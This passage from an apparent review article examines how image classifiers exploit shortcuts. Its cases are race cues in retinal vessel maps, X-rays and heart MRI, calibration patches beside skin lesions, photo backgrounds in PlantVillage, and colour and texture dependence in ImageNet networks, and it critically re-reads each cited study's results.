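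| Only 10 and below | 0.851 / 0.945 | 0.949 / 0.997 | 0.913 / 0.994 |
| Only 75 to 150 | 0.807 / 0.972 | 0.807 / 0.973 | 0.773 / 0.972 |

The completely black images serve as a control. They contain nothing that could distinguish the babies, and the networks scored at chance on them.

Binarising and thinning removed surprisingly little information about race. With all grey levels kept, binarising raised the image-level score from 0.938 to 0.960. Raising the threshold was more effective, but it also erased the vessels needed for diagnosis. At a threshold of 200, the vessels were hard to make out, yet the image-level scores were still around 0.7. The scores approached chance only at 250, where almost no pixels were left. Coyner and colleagues did not measure how well a model could diagnose the disease from the thresholded maps.

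A second member of the team repeated part of the experiment with a different split, a slightly larger group of babies and another training procedure. The image-level scores were 0.98 for colour and 0.97 for grey maps, so a mistake in the original split is unlikely to explain the earlier results. *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the study, reports the same main scores as the preprint and concludes that removing information about race from fundus photographs can be very difficult.

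### How a black image can identify race

The maps that contain only pixel values up to 10 look black to a person because their brightest pixels are below 4% of full brightness. A network receives pixel values as numbers, and the difference between 0 and 7 is the same as between 200 and 207. The grey version of these maps scored 0.945 on infants. The article's text gives a range of 0.945 to 0.994 for the three versions, but its table lists 0.997 for the binarised one.

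The grey version looks black, but binarising turns its faint pixels white, so a person can see a haze of marks across the image. This also explains how binarising could make race easier to predict, even though it usually discards information. Here it amplified differences that were almost invisible, and the image-level score for these maps rose from 0.851 to 0.949.

A level of 10 corresponds to a probability of 4%, so the U-Net gave these pixels very little chance of being main vessels. Binarised maps made from them scored nearly as high as those with every level (0.949 against 0.960), and much higher than those with only levels of 50 and above (0.846). Much of the information about race therefore seems to lie in the small probabilities that the U-Net assigned to the background. The evidence isn't conclusive, because setting the brighter pixels to 0 leaves the vessels as dark gaps in the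 faint background, and a network could still learn their shape from the outline.

### Different vessels or a biased segmentation

Coyner and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that retinal vessels differ, on average, between Black and White babies. They cite a study that found wider vessels in Black people after adjusting for age, sex and imaging site, and another that found differences in width, branching and twisting among Chinese, Malay and Indian people, whose eyes have similar pigmentation. Width alone can't explain the results, since the thinned maps still scored 0.882. But thinning preserves the layout and branching of the vessels, so differences in those could contribute.

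They favour the other explanation, that the U-Net's output depends on pigmentation. About 93% of the babies in its training data were White. In darker eyes, it might have more trouble finding the edges of vessels or following them to the border of the image. It might also confuse retinal vessels with those of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, which shows through more in lightly pigmented eyes. The number of marked pixels fits this explanation, since it differed clearly between the groups in the untouched maps. Even in the thresholded and thinned maps, the U-Net seemed to have marked more of the major vessels in White babies.

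They see one problem with this explanation, which is that the U-Net had trained on greyscale photographs with adjusted contrast and so had never received any colour. But greyscale conversion doesn't make two differently pigmented eyes look the same. A choroidal vessel visible in colour may still be visible in grey, and a retinal vessel may still stand out more against one background than another. The U-Net could turn these residual colour cues into differences in the map. Training on grey images is therefore weaker evidence against the explanation than it first appears.

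The hospital is another possible source. The babies came from several American centres, which may have differed both in the race of their patients and in how staff took the photographs. Coyner and colleagues split the data by baby, not by hospital, so photographs from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. They also compared birth weight and age between the groups. The only significant difference was in the training set, where the Black babies were about a week older when photographed. A network that had learned to use age would have gained little from it on the test babies.

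### Tests that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would change the pigmentation while keeping the vessels fixed. Researchers could recolour a photograph of a White baby's eye to resemble a darker fundus, run the U-Net on both versions and pass both maps to the race network. Any change in the prediction would then have to come from the segmentation. Realistic recolouring would be difficult because more pigment also hides the choroidal vessels, which a simple tint would leave visible.

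Matching real eyes by pigmentation avoids that problem, and it has recently become easier. In *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025) developed a continuous measure of fundus pigmentation. Their program masks out the vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and averages the colour of the remaining background, ignoring brightness. It then reduces this average to one number, higher for more pigmented eyes. They calculated the score for 44,320 adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of the 20 genetic regions associated with the score, 17 were already linked to hair, skin or eye colour, which is good evidence that it measures pigment.

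The average pigmentation score differed between ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped widely. Researchers could therefore select Black and White participants with the same scores and train a network to predict race from their vessel maps alone. If its accuracy fell to chance, pigmentation would be the likely source of the earlier success. If it stayed accurate, the vessels or some other difference between the groups would have to be responsible. Keeping hospitals separate would help to rule out differences in photography.

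Researchers could also train a network to predict the pigment score from the vessel maps of White participants only. Success would show that the maps contain information about pigmentation even when race doesn't vary. However, one of the genetic regions linked to the score is also linked to how twisted the small arteries are, so the maps might contain a little information about pigment through real anatomy.

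Both experiments would need some adjustment for babies. Rajesh and colleagues studied adults and used different cameras, and scores from separate datasets can be compared only after they are fitted to one scale.

Measurements of adult vessels are also inconclusive. In the conference abstract *Is Artificial intelligence (AI) enabled retinal vasculometry key to the identification age*, Rudnicka, Welikala and colleagues (2025) used a program called QUARTZ to analyse retinal images from 88,052 UK Biobank participants. Black and Asian participants had wider arterioles (small arteries) than White participants, venules (small veins) that were 5 to 6 micrometres narrower, and a lower density of vessels. These differences were larger than those associated with risk factors for heart disease. If the differences are real, even an unbiased segmentation would contain information about race.

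Another program, AutoMorph, gave partly opposite results on the same cohort. In *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used it on 6,843 participants with no recorded illness. Their summary measure of vein width averaged 158 pixels for Black participants and 149 for White participants, and vessel density was generally higher in Black and Asian participants. Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of healthy people or from different definitions of width. Age may also contribute to the difference in raw averages, since the Black participants were younger (about 48 against 54) and veins narrow with age. Injety and colleagues acknowledge that measurements of retinal vessels vary between programs.

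The reversal makes it risky to treat a difference in segmented vessels as a difference in anatomy, which gives some support to the segmentation explanation. But Rajesh and colleagues also used AutoMorph and found that vessels and optic disc took up a similar share of the image in each ethnic group. The U-Net marked much more in babies with lighter eyes, so this result suggests that segmentation programs don't always do that. The patterns could still differ between groups even if the areas are equal.

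### Grey values without any anatomy

Pigmentation can't explain similar results from X-rays, which don't record skin or eye colour. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they can't recognise race in such images.

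Obvious differences between the patients explained only a small part of the models' ability to predict race. Models given only body-mass index scored 0.55, those given only disease labels scored at most 0.61, and those given age, sex, disease and body build together scored 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the score for Black patients at about 0.95. A network trained on data with equal disease distributions scored only 0.75, so disease may have played a larger part than the label-only scores suggest, unless balancing the data left too few images.

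Degrading the X-rays didn't reliably stop networks from predicting race either. Networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. They usually did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole, and they did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all the anatomy by reducing each of 298,827 chest X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each grey level. This is a cue-only baseline, like the colour histograms for colon tissue. A method based on decision trees predicted race from these percentages with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, and a simple neural network scored 0.69.

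Gichoya and colleagues had scored 0.50 with average pixel thresholds for different tissues, so the full distribution of grey levels, which scored 0.77, seems to contain information that a few averages miss. Networks given the whole X-ray score well above 0.77, so they must also use how the grey levels are arranged.

Coyner and colleagues' thinned retinal maps keep the position of lines but discard brightness. Burns and colleagues did almost the opposite, reducing X-rays to counts that preserve brightness without position. Race remained predictable in both cases, so removing one type of information does not guarantee that the rest is neutral.

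The grey-level counts also don't show whether the difference comes from the patients or from how staff took the X-rays. More tissue absorbs more radiation, but exposure settings change the grey levels too. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites evidence that technical factors, such as the direction from which staff take an X-ray, contribute substantially to race prediction. Part of the cue would then come from the equipment and procedure, much as a laboratory's stain does.

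### Heart scans with the heart removed

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) found that most of the information about race in heart MRI scans lay outside the heart. They trained separate networks to predict race from different versions of the scans, which came from 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank participants matched by age and sex and all scanned at one site.

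| Version of the scan | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9 |
| Heart blurred out | 91.3 |
| Outlines of the heart drawn by experts, without the image | 74.2 |
| Image cropped closely around the heart | 55.4 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Blurring the heart lowered the network's score by less than five points, while cropping out most of the rest of the body lowered it by more than 40. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network highlighted fat under the skin and other tissue around the heart in 42% of the test images, imaging artefacts in 50% and the heart itself in only 6%.

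A network scored 74.2% when predicting race from outlines alone, which experts had drawn from the same hearts without knowing the participants' race. This contradicts the conclusion that the heart contains almost no information about race. The outlines may have helped because they also record where the heart sits in the full image, which cropping discards. The network trained on cropped scans may also have failed to learn subtle differences in shape from only a few hundred of them. Its score near chance after retraining means that this network found nothing useful, but the scans could still contain information about race.

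Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to 55.4% when they matched participants by body-mass index as well as age. This is the same figure as for the cropped images, and it is surprisingly low. The average index was 28.6 for Black participants and 26.9 for White participants, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each group. If the values are normally distributed, a rule based only on the index would be right about 57% of the time, so the index can't account for most of the original 95.9% accuracy. Someone should confirm the matched result before anyone relies on it.

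As another test, ophthalmologists could trace the retinal vessels by hand, without knowing the babies' race, and researchers could train a network to predict race from the tracings. If this network were much less accurate than one trained on the U-Net's vessel maps, that would suggest the U-Net's segmentation was adding information about race. High accuracy would be harder to interpret, because ophthalmologists may also miss faint vessels in dark eyes.

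### Predicting race and using it in a diagnosis

All the scores so far come from networks trained to predict race. These scores show that an image contains information about race, but a network trained to find a disease might ignore it. Gichoya and colleagues say their work established no new differences in diagnostic accuracy between races, yet they write that models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. That claim relies on earlier reports of unequal accuracy, since they did not test whether a diagnostic model's predictions depended on race.

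Even finding race in the internal features of a working model doesn't show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues trained networks to outline the heart, with training sets that ranged from all Black to all White participants. In every case, a simple classifier could identify race from the network's internal features with about 95% accuracy. The network trained only on White participants could not have learned a rule based on race, because race never varied in its training data. Its features presumably separated the groups because the scans themselves differed.

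Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, froze its features and trained a new final layer to predict race from those features. The area under the ROC curve was 0.639, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race from the start. The diagnostic network's features evidently contained little of the available information about race in a form that one layer could extract.

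Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the race score from 0.623 to 0.593 on images from another hospital, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance (0.742 to 0.738). Blanking out everything outside the lungs lowered the race score to 0.566, but diagnostic performance fell to 0.696. Neither change meaningfully changed the race score on images from the original hospital, so the benefit of cropping is modest.

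Other evidence suggests that some diagnostic models do use race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes the same researchers' earlier work on brain scans, which concluded that models for Alzheimer's disease exploited sex and race. The researchers compared maps of the regions that influenced the diagnosis with maps of the regions that influenced predictions of sex and race. Agreement between such maps supports the conclusion, but a region can matter for both tasks for different reasons.

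A more direct approach is to change the apparent race in an image and check whether the diagnosis changes. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) train an image generator to produce versions of an X-ray that differ in a patient attribute, such as race, but keep the same anatomy and signs of disease. They run the diagnostic model on these versions and use a statistical test to check whether its output depends on the attribute. On artificial data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in ten were biased, only about a third of the flagged models would be biased. The method also depends on the generator changing nothing relevant to the disease, which is hard to verify when radiologists can't see the attribute being changed.

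Coyner and colleagues could not test diagnoses in this way because they had chosen only babies with healthy vessels. They report that models for retinopathy of prematurity built on the same U-Net have performed well in various populations. They recommend measuring a model's accuracy separately in each relevant group, whether it receives photographs or vessel maps.

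## Coloured patches beside skin lesions and backgrounds behind plant leaves

In tissue slides and retinal images, the colour cue shares pixels with the anatomy, so removing one disturbs the other. In two other widely used collections, the most obvious cue lies outside the object. Many photographs of benign skin lesions include a coloured patch on the nearby skin, and photographs of plant leaves show the sheet under the leaf. Researchers can cut out such a cue, paste it into another picture or train a model on it alone.

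### Coloured patches in the ISIC archive

The ISIC Archive is a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 21,804 of these photographs in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. An oval coloured patch, used as a colour calibration chart, appears beside 8,973 (46%) of the 19,298 benign lesions and none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

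Labelling every lesion with a patch benign and ranking all others as equally suspicious would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 and would label no cancer in this collection benign. Yet the correlation between patch and diagnosis is only about 0.30, because more than half of the benign lesions have no patch.

A modest correlation between an artefact and the diagnosis is therefore only weak evidence that networks don't exploit the artefact. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artefacts by hand in a smaller ISIC set of 2,594 images: patches, rulers, ink marks, hair, dark corners, and the bubbles and borders of the gel used in the examination. They found that each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They suggest that networks may combine several weak cues or, more probably, exploit differences in equipment that people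 can't see. The patch figures add a third possibility, that networks use a cue that is often absent but always predicts the diagnosis correctly when present.

### Cutting patches out and pasting them in

Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the images. They kept the layers that extract features as they were after earlier training on other photographs, and adjusted only the final layers. Then they edited the test images in two ways:

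- To remove a patch from a benign image, they used inpainting, in which a second network fills a masked area with plausible pixels. They had trained this network to fill oval holes near the edges of images without patches, so that it would paint only skin.
- To insert a patch into a malignant image, they copied one from a benign image. They discarded the results in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

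They measured the effect of each edit as the average of

|P(edited image) − P(original image)|

where P is the network's probability for the correct class. They counted a lesion as malignant if its probability of being malignant passed 0.4. The table also includes a second network, which they trained after removing the patches from the training images.

| Test images | Original network, correct (%) | Retrained network, correct (%) |
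|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their patches | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| The same images, patches removed | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Malignant, as collected | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| The same images, patches inserted | 19.1 | 51.2 |

Removing the patch raised the original network's predicted probability of cancer for 99.7% of the benign lesions. The probabilities changed by 0.268 on average, and 21.1% of the classifications changed. Inserting a patch had a larger effect, with an average change of 0.462 and 69.5% of the classifications changed. The article's text describes the 69.5% as a share of the cancers that the network had first classified correctly, but the share of cancers detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, so the 69.5% is a share of all 361 cancers. The network missed about 78% of the cancers it had detected before the patch was inserted.

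Some of the difference between 21.1% and 69.5% comes from the cut-off of 0.4. Benign images with patches started with probabilities of cancer close to zero, so a rise of 0.268 left most of them below it. The average changes, which are a fairer comparison, differ by a factor of less than two. The network's training images also included no cancers with a patch beside them, so training never penalised it for relying on the patch over the lesion.

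Nauta and colleagues also checked whether the editing itself disturbed the network. When they repainted random ovals in images without patches, the share of malignant lesions classified correctly fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, and the share of benign ones rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. Inpainting therefore pushed predictions slightly towards benign, whereas using it to remove a patch had pushed them towards malignant. In the malignant images, they also painted skin over the area that an inserted patch would cover. This caused no drop comparable to the one from inserting a patch, so the network was reacting to the patch and not to the loss of the skin underneath.

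The patches also inflated the ordinary test score. The original network classified 75.0% of all benign test lesions correctly, but only 53.7% of those without a patch. In a clinic that didn't use patches, the network might therefore flag nearly half of the benign lesions as cancer, if they resembled the test lesions without a patch.

### Training on cleaned images

Training on images without patches caused little loss of accuracy on the full test set. The retrained network detected 86.8% of cancers, compared with 90.2% for the original, and classified 77.5% of benign lesions correctly, compared with 75.0%. Removing patches from the test images now changed only 0.6% of its predictions.

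Inserting patches into malignant images still changed the predictions for 33.5% of them, which is surprising because the network was trained on images cleaned of patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest distribution shift as the reason, since the cleaned training images contained nothing like a bright oval. Incomplete cleaning might also have contributed. The masks they took from an earlier study didn't always cover the whole patch, and although they enlarged the masks, any coloured remnants would still have appeared only beside benign lesions.

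The 36-point difference between 69.5 and 33.5 doesn't measure the shortcut's effect, because the original network had trained on thousands of patches, so their unfamiliarity can't have affected it in the same way.

The retrained network also correctly classified 99.3% of benign images whose patches had been removed, but only 58.6% of benign images that had never had one. Something other than the patch must distinguish the two groups. Nauta and colleagues think patches may occur mostly beside lesions that are clearly benign. If the patched photographs came from particular clinics, the network could also recognise them by the camera or lighting, which inpainting would not change.

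A third candidate is the inpainting, which appeared only in benign images in the training set. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence that the network used it. But inpainting random ovals lowered cancer detection by 7.5 points in the retrained network and 3.2 points in the original, so a small effect is possible.

### Covering the lesion instead

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did the reverse and removed the lesion. They worked in three steps, training and testing a new network on each version of the images:

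1. They blackened the lesion but left its outline visible.
2. They covered the lesion with a black rectangle, which hides the outline but still indicates the size.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, enough to cover 70% of a picture if the lesion is in the centre.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues added versions of the images with a neutral background, in which the average of all the training images replaces everything outside the lesion. They ran the experiment within the ISIC set of 2,594 images, and also trained on that set and tested on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

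| Lesion | ISIC | Atlas | ISIC, neutral background | Atlas, neutral background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Blackened, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Under a rectangle | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Under a large rectangle | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

With the large rectangle, the networks still scored 0.711 and 0.715. Completely black images gave 0.50, as expected. Bissoto and colleagues note that 157 German dermatologists averaged only 0.67 in an earlier study, where they could see the lesions in full. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, but a network that can't use the lesion should score far lower than they did.

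Coloured patches can't explain the Atlas result, because the Atlas images have none. The tests with neutral backgrounds suggest that the lesion's shape, size and position may contribute. Only these should differ between pictures once the lesion is black and an average image has replaced the rest. Networks given such pictures scored 0.727 on ISIC, not far below the 0.773 that networks reached with the real skin around the black area. Dermatologists use an irregular outline and a large diameter as diagnostic signs, so part of the score may be legitimate.

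Even the large rectangle reveals something about the lesion's position and size, because it is centred on the lesion and grows when the lesion is too big for 250 pixels. Networks trained on covered lesions seem to use this information, since Bissoto and colleagues found that the networks treated images with lesions of similar size and position as alike. Size is also less reliable in these photographs than in a clinic, because the images have no standard scale.

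On ISIC, real surroundings raised the score under the large rectangle from 0.598 to 0.711. That gain must come from the skin, the artefacts or how the picture was taken. According to the 2019 study, the edges are unlikely to contain useful medical information, but according to the 2020 study, the surrounding skin may provide real context for a diagnosis.

The 2020 study also included a conflict test, in which artefacts were paired with opposite diagnoses in training and testing. The Inception-v4 network scored 0.526, barely above chance, although it scored 0.785 on the Atlas images. A smaller network scored 0.447. Training it to unlearn the seven labelled artefacts raised that to 0.514, and neutral backgrounds raised it to 0.624. Neither method solved the problem, partly because hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion itself and can't be cut away with the background.

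### Eight pixels behind a leaf

PlantVillage has about 54,300 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops, in 38 classes such as "potato, late blight" and "potato, healthy". The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and took its picture outdoors, in sun or under cloud. Networks regularly score above 98% on this collection.

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every photograph to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. A random forest trained on the resulting 24 colour values correctly identified the crop and its disease in 49.0% of the test images, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 classes. On MNIST, where the edges of the images contain almost no information about the digit, the same procedure scored 11.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

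Noyan attributes the result to capture bias, which comes from differences in equipment, lighting and the habits of whoever took the pictures. If someone photographed most leaves of one class in a single session, the photos would have the same background sheet and similar daylight, and a model could recognise the session from eight pixels.

The 49.0% may overstate or understate how well background colour predicts the label. Noyan split the photographs at random, and PlantVillage often has several pictures of one leaf, so part of the score may come from leaves that appear in both the training and test sets. A leaf that reaches the edge of the picture could also put its own colour into one of the eight pixels. But Noyan used less than 0.1% of the background and did not tune the model, so the full background could well give a higher score.

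### Why high scores on three versions leave the question open

The makers of PlantVillage worried about such cues from the start. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) made a greyscale version of the dataset and a version without backgrounds. They trained separate networks on each to test whether the networks learned about disease or only about how the pictures had been collected. The table shows their best setting and one of their hardest.

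| Version | GoogLeNet, pretrained, 80% of images for training (%) | AlexNet, trained from scratch, 20% for training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.35 | 91.30 |
| Greyscale | 97.98 | 85.53 |
| Background removed | 99.24 | 89.69 |

In the best setting, the whole range is less than one and a half points. This is some evidence that neither colour nor background matters much, but not strong evidence, because no version removes every cue. Greyscale conversion keeps differences in background brightness, such as that between a black sheet and a grey one. Removing the background leaves the light that fell on the leaf and the sharpness of the photograph. Each network was trained afresh and could use whatever cues remained.

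Suppose the background and the lighting on the leaf each identify the class 98% of the time. Removing either one would barely lower the score, even if no network had learned anything about disease. Real symptoms that remain in all three versions would produce the same pattern, so these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

When Mohanty and colleagues cut the leaves out of their backgrounds, they also corrected colour casts, which they describe as very strong in some parts of the collection. The 99.24% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the background alone.

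Noyan tried to show directly that a cue remains in the leaf after the background is removed. A model given only one number, the picture's blurriness, scored 11.7% on whole photographs, 10.8% on backgrounds and 10.0% on leaves without backgrounds. Noyan concludes that removing the background doesn't remove the bias. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the eight-pixel result. The classes differ in size, so a model can beat the 2.6% chance rate just by favouring common ones, and a leaf's measured blur may depend on its veins or spots as well as on the camera.

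The networks scored much lower on photographs from elsewhere. On two sets of 121 and 119 images from online sources, the best networks scored 31.4% and 31.7%. One of these networks had trained on images without backgrounds and the other on colour images, so removing the background did not reliably raise scores. Mohanty and colleagues expected that more varied training images alone would raise these scores substantially. Noyan suspects bias in the collection, which more pictures of the same kind would not fix. The fall from 99% to 31% fits both views, since either distribution shift or a shortcut could cause it.

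### Testing networks trained on whole leaves

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four network designs on whole photographs of leaves from a 15-class version of PlantVillage. They then tested the networks on squares of 20 by 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre of each picture, enlarged to the usual input size. Accuracy averaged 87.5% on whole pictures and 12.9% on the squares, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

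Even the 12.9% may overstate how much the squares revealed, because the centre square can contain leaf and the classes are unequal. On DeepWeeds, one of seven other plant collections in the study, the networks scored 51.7% on the squares, where random guessing would give 11.1%. Their advantage over guessing almost disappeared when Dalal and colleagues tested equal numbers of images from every class, apparently because the networks had been giving the most common answers. On OpenSprayer, a two-class set of weed images, the score of about 70% changed much less. The team ran this check only on the four collections with the largest effects, which did not include PlantVillage.

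Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, also used 15 classes. Their network scored 98.97% on whole pictures, 96.62% on leaves on a black background and 23.58% on backgrounds with the leaf blacked out. Guessing at random among 15 classes would score about 6.7%, but always naming the largest class, which has 3,209 of the 20,638 images, would score about 15.5%. The backgrounds therefore added less than a comparison with random guessing suggests.

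This network had already been trained in a way meant to reduce the problem. In its last stage of training, a third of the images showed leaves on a black background and another third showed leaves on random noise. Molhi and colleagues don't report the leaf-only and background-only scores from before that stage, so it is unclear how much it helped.

Their cut-outs are also imperfect. The black hole in a background image keeps the outline of the leaf, which can reveal the crop. They found the leaves using fixed colour limits, a method they admit may struggle with discoloured tissue. Brown, diseased areas, which are part of the intended signal, could therefore end up in the background image instead of the leaf image.

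They summarise the result as a coefficient,

(98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

and interpret it as the share of the network's predictive ability that comes from the leaf. The formula doesn't support that reading. A network that ignored backgrounds completely would still get some answers right by chance, so it would score below 1. The leaf-only images also retained 97.6% of the original accuracy, which by the same logic would be the leaf's share.

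### Pasting in a cue and training on it alone

Pasting a coloured patch beside a lesion changes neither the network nor the lesion, so any change in the prediction must come from the edit. The result applies only to that trained network. Nauta and colleagues tested two networks with the same design and almost the same overall accuracy, but the patch changed twice as many predictions in one as in the other.

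Noyan's random forest, like the networks trained to predict race from retinal images, measures only how much information is available. Dalal and colleagues' low scores on small squares suggest that networks trained on whole leaves may use little of this information. But an enlarged square is so unlike a leaf photograph that a network could rely on the background in normal pictures and still fail on the square.

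Either measurement can be high while the other is low. The patches provide limited information because 54% of benign lesions lack one. But where a patch did appear, the original network missed most of the cancers it had previously detected. A background could provide far more information and still have little effect on a network that had learned the symptoms well.

None of these four plant studies tested a trained network on leaves moved to the background of another class. Like the inserted-patch test for skin lesions, this would show whether the prediction depends on the leaf or the sheet behind it. It would probably understate the problem, because the leaf would keep the lighting from its original session. Lighting affects the whole picture, as stain does in colon tissue, so it can't be cut out as cleanly as a skin patch or the squares added to Fashion-MNIST.

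## Recognising everyday objects without colour or texture

Researchers have also tested how much networks depend on colour to recognise ordinary objects such as cars, cats and clocks, without suspecting a particular fault in the image collection, such as calibration patches or background sheets. Colour is often a legitimate sign of what such an object is, since lemons are yellow and fire engines are usually red, so a large dependence on colour isn't necessarily a shortcut.

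### Early greyscale tests

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested three networks trained on ImageNet on colour and greyscale photographs of 16 kinds of object. Three people did the same task. They saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, which limits how long the brain can keep processing the image. This made the comparison fairer, because the networks process each image in a single pass.

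Greyscale lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.81% on average and people's by 1.88%. The drop was statistically significant for all three networks but not for people on average. The study had only three observers, and they differed in how well they coped with greyscale, so it provides little evidence about the size of the gap between people and networks.

Colour was removed only from the test images, so some of the networks' loss in accuracy may come from the images being unfamiliar and not from the missing colour. Another experiment in the same study shows how large the effect of unfamiliarity can be. Fairly mild random noise lowered the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, from 89.9% to 44.0%. People's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%, so the noisy pictures evidently still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. The loss from greyscale was small by comparison.

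### Birds, flowers and pets in the wrong colours

The average of 4.81% doesn't hold for other collections. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the colour images of six collections. They tested it on each collection in the original colours, in greyscale, and with the red, green and blue values swapped, which turns a red strawberry blue. They trained the network once from scratch and once from a version already trained on ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with original colours, in greyscale and with swapped colours.

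| Collection | Classes | Trained from scratch (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3 / 64.1 / 52.5 | 88.1 / 80.6 / 73.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 68.6 / 47.8 / 31.8 | 88.5 / 72.1 / 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (mixed objects) | 100 | 59.1 / 29.9 / 22.9 | 61.4 / 34.1 / 31.5 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0 / 16.9 / 9.7 | 97.4 / 64.8 / 56.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.9 / 19.4 / 15.5 | 47.5 / 24.4 / 22.0 |
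| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 61.4 / 12.4 / 6.0 | 77.4 / 31.0 / 17.6 |

(The article labels some of the Tiny ImageNet results STL-10, apparently by mistake.)

Without pretraining, the network kept 91% of its accuracy on STL-10 in greyscale but only 20% on birds. Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100 and the flower dataset have almost the same number of classes, yet the network kept 51% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 18% on the flowers. A simpler explanation is that many bird and flower species differ in colour. A person who couldn't see colour would also confuse some of them, so colour is part of the intended signal in those datasets.

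Pretraining reduced the dependence on colour, but unevenly. The share of accuracy retained when colour was removed rose from 18% to 67% for flowers and from 20% to 40% for birds, but hardly changed for STL-10. Three other network designs, trained from scratch, showed similar patterns across the collections, so the data seem to affect colour dependence more than the design does.

Singh and colleagues also tried to reduce the network's dependence on colour. They took the pretrained network, trained it further on pictures with randomly altered colours and randomly swapped colour channels, then finished its training on ordinary pictures. For birds, accuracy with swapped colours rose from 17.6% to 69.9%, but accuracy with the original colours fell from 77.4% to 71.5%. For flowers, accuracy with swapped colours rose from 56.3% to 96.2%, and accuracy with the original colours fell by only 0.2 points.

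The treated bird network still scored only 45.4% in greyscale, compared with 69.9% with swapped colours. It had trained on swapped channels but not on greyscale, so familiarity may explain the gap. But swapping also keeps a red patch distinct from the feathers around it, whereas greyscale can make two colours of the same brightness indistinguishable. These scores don't show which explanation matters more.

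### Silhouettes and the distribution-shift objection

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, removed more than colour. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and made three stripped versions:

- greyscale, which keeps the object's shape and its texture (the repeating pattern of a surface, such as fur);
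- silhouettes, with the object filled in black, which keep only the outline;
- edge drawings, which keep the outline and some inner lines.

People and four ImageNet networks recognised almost all of the colour photographs and did just as well on the greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings. The obvious interpretation is that the networks need texture but not colour.

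The greyscale half of that result comes from easy images. Geirhos and colleagues had replaced every colour photograph that any of the four networks got wrong, because they needed correctly classified images for a later experiment. The networks also only had to choose among broad categories such as "bird", and removing colour affects that choice far less than a choice among 200 species.

The researchers themselves raised an objection to the silhouette test. The networks had trained on natural photographs, which look very different from solid black shapes on white. A network that relied entirely on outlines in ordinary pictures might still fail on a silhouette, because the inside of the object and the contrast at its edge are so unusual. People have had years of practice with simplified images such as road signs and cartoons. The networks' low scores could therefore come from distribution shift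 and be weak evidence about texture.

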